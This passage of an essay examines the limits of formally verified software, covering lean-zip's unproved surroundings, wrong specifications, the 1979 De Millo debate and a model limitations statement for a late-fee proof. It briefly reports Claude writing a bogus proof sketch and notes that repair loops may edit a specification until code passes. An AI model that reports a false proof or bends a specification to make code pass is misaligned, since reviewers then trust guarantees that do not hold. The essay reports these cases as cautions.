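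#### Correct proofs with faulty surroundings

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, the verified zlib implementation mentioned earlier, and proved it correct. kirancodes.me describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. The experimenter had Claude search for bugs, but first removed all theorems and documentation for fear that Claude would give up if it knew the code was verified. People may also give up looking for bugs when they are told that code is verified.

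Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and made over 105 million test runs without finding a memory error in the verified code. They did find two faults outside it:

- Lean's runtime adds 24 bytes to the size of each array that a program requests. If the request is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round, and the runtime reserves about 23 bytes for a vast amount of data.
- Lean-zip's archive reader trusts the file size stated in a ZIP file. A 156-byte file that claims to contain exabytes of data makes the program crash. No theorem covered the archive reader.

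One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing its compressor's output returns the original data, if that data is under a gigabyte. The theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both copied their input unchanged, and it covers only files that lean-zip compressed, not files from an attacker. The developers proved more, but a user can't tell from the phrase "verified zlib" which guarantees apply.

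Even proved code can fail if the proof ignores resources. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Checking tools can also have bugs. Donaldson reports that fuzzing exposed errors in commercial tools that chip designers rely on to approve hardware, though the vendors have since fixed them.

A proof about a formal model can also miss a fault in the code. Category Labs proved that accepted transactions can pay their fees, but a computer on its test network later crashed because an accepted transaction couldn't. While programmers were writing the balance check, colleagues had changed what reading a balance meant in another part of the code. The theorem was still true of the model. The company fixed the bug before the public launch and later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

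Tests can find many faults in a proved program's surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found, mostly by simulating lost packets, failed disk operations and similar failures. None of these tests would expose the error on day 30.

### The dispute over trusting proofs

Doubts about the word "verified" are almost as old as program proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use the result. They expected verification to fail because nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also thought fully automatic verifiers were impossible, and predicted that no real program would ever receive the message "VERIFIED".

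The paper provoked a set of letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, and people still disagree about it. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) says that the editor of a book of classic computer science papers passed on a colleague's complaint about the paper.

The predictions have turned out wrong. A small, well-tested program can check millions of lines of proof that nobody reads, so the length of a proof is no longer a good reason to distrust it. But other arguments in the paper concern the specification, and they have held up much better:

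- A requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so at some point someone has to make an informal step between them, which no proof covers.
- A proof has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins. De Millo and colleagues worried about engineers adjusting each to fit the other after a failure. A repair loop that edits the specification until the code passes does this automatically.
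- A programmer who sees "VERIFIED" doesn't know within what limits the program will work, and people who believe that a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

De Millo and colleagues also observed that nobody had ever verified a COBOL system that prints real cheques, and that the French railways' payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. An AI model could probably prove such a payroll program correct now, but somebody would still have to confirm that the rates are right.

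Researchers now often concede this part of the argument. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* acknowledges that its approach moves trust rather than removing it, and that no human has read some of the code its checkers rely on. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) expects a better programming language to help only to a limited extent with wrong specifications, because a program's purpose usually lies in the outside world.

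Defenders of formal methods reply that even an imperfect specification finds bugs. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a tool that compares code with specifications written by language models, and reports 522 new bugs. In one compiler, the tool found 339 bugs, whereas simply prompting a language model to check whether the code met its specification found 57. Cheng and colleagues found 207 new bugs with Specula, including one in MongoDB that could delete the wrong data.

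At Category Labs, a formal specification helped Claude Opus 4.8 find the balance bug before anyone had proved anything. Claude had repeatedly missed the bug when it had the C++ code and the design document. After the company gave it a formal specification of the function, Claude first wrote a bogus proof sketch, then found the bug when told to look for a counterexample. The company has also seen agents spend days trying to prove a false property, then refute it immediately when asked to.

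These results are good evidence for using inferred specifications to search for bugs, but much weaker evidence for trusting code that passes. When code violates a specification, the tool can usually produce a concrete case, such as a fee of 0.00 on day 30, and somebody can decide whether the result is wrong. If the specification was wrong instead, the false alarm wastes some time. But when code satisfies a wrong specification, the tool produces no such case to examine.

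Defenders also argue that proofs narrow what people must review. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the bugs were in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines, and a specification is often shorter and simpler than the program. This argument is strong when applied to a sorting routine or a no-crash theorem. It is weaker for the late fee, where the formal rule is about as long as the code. De Millo and colleagues likewise observed that the specifications of real-world systems are often as large as the programs. In such cases, a proof saves the reviewer little work unless somebody also explains the rule in words that the billing department can check.

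### What an honest report of a proof states

The Ariane Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations, and believed that one would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. A proof needs a similar declaration. Category Labs' account is a good model. It states the main property in one sentence and says that the proof relies on seven assumptions about how transactions are executed and that the half of the mechanism written in Rust is still unverified. It also names useful properties that nobody has proved, such as never cancelling a transaction unnecessarily.

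At a minimum, a reader needs to know the property in plain words, where it came from, who approved it, what the proof assumes, which cases are undecided and which parts the proof doesn't cover. The following statement is for a hypothetical case in which engineers proved the Dafny version of the corrected late-fee program and a C translation runs in production.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Program | The Dafny version of `LateFee`, after the correction of 1 December 2026. The proof doesn't apply to other versions. |
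| Property | At every branch except 47, a customer who owes at least 100.00 and is at least 30 days overdue pays a fee of 2% of the amount owed, rounded down to the cent and capped at 50.00. Other customers at these branches pay no fee. |
| Source | The rule comes from the written late-fee policy. The policy is unclear about part payments, so the company chose to apply the 100.00 minimum to the amount still owed. A language model drafted the formal rule, and an engineer compared it with the policy. |
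| Approval | The head of billing approved the rule above, including the decision on part payments, on 27 November 2026. |
| Assumptions | `days` is the number of days after the due date, and `balance` is the amount still owed, in cents. Dafny's verifier works correctly. |
| Undecided | Branch 47 customers pay no fee, as before. The legal department is checking whether an agreement requires this. The proof shows only that their treatment hasn't changed. |
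| Not covered | The C translation gave the same fees on 50,000 test bills, but nobody has proved that it always will. It overflows if a balance reaches 10,737,418.24. The proof also excludes the job that calculates `days`, the nightly job that posts fees and might post one twice, and the reminder letters. |

A shorter label for the status page could be "proved to follow the late-fee policy, except at branch 47", which is less impressive than "verified" but gives a manager something to act on.

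An equally honest statement for the wrong specification would list the property as "no fee until day 31", its source as "inferred from the code by a language model", and its approver as "nobody". A billing clerk could object to the property. Even a manager who had forgotten the policy would see that nobody had approved it, and would have good reason to keep the spot checks.

The statement also has to stay up to date. Engineers can rerun the verifier whenever the code changes, but it won't detect a change in the policy or in how another job counts days. Somebody has to be responsible for the list of assumptions and review it when the policy or surrounding systems change. The program can check some assumptions itself, such as the limit on the balance, but the response to a failed check needs as much thought as the check itself. Ariane's guidance unit detected its error and shut down as specified.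 A billing program that finds an impossible balance should probably set that bill aside for a clerk and process the rest.
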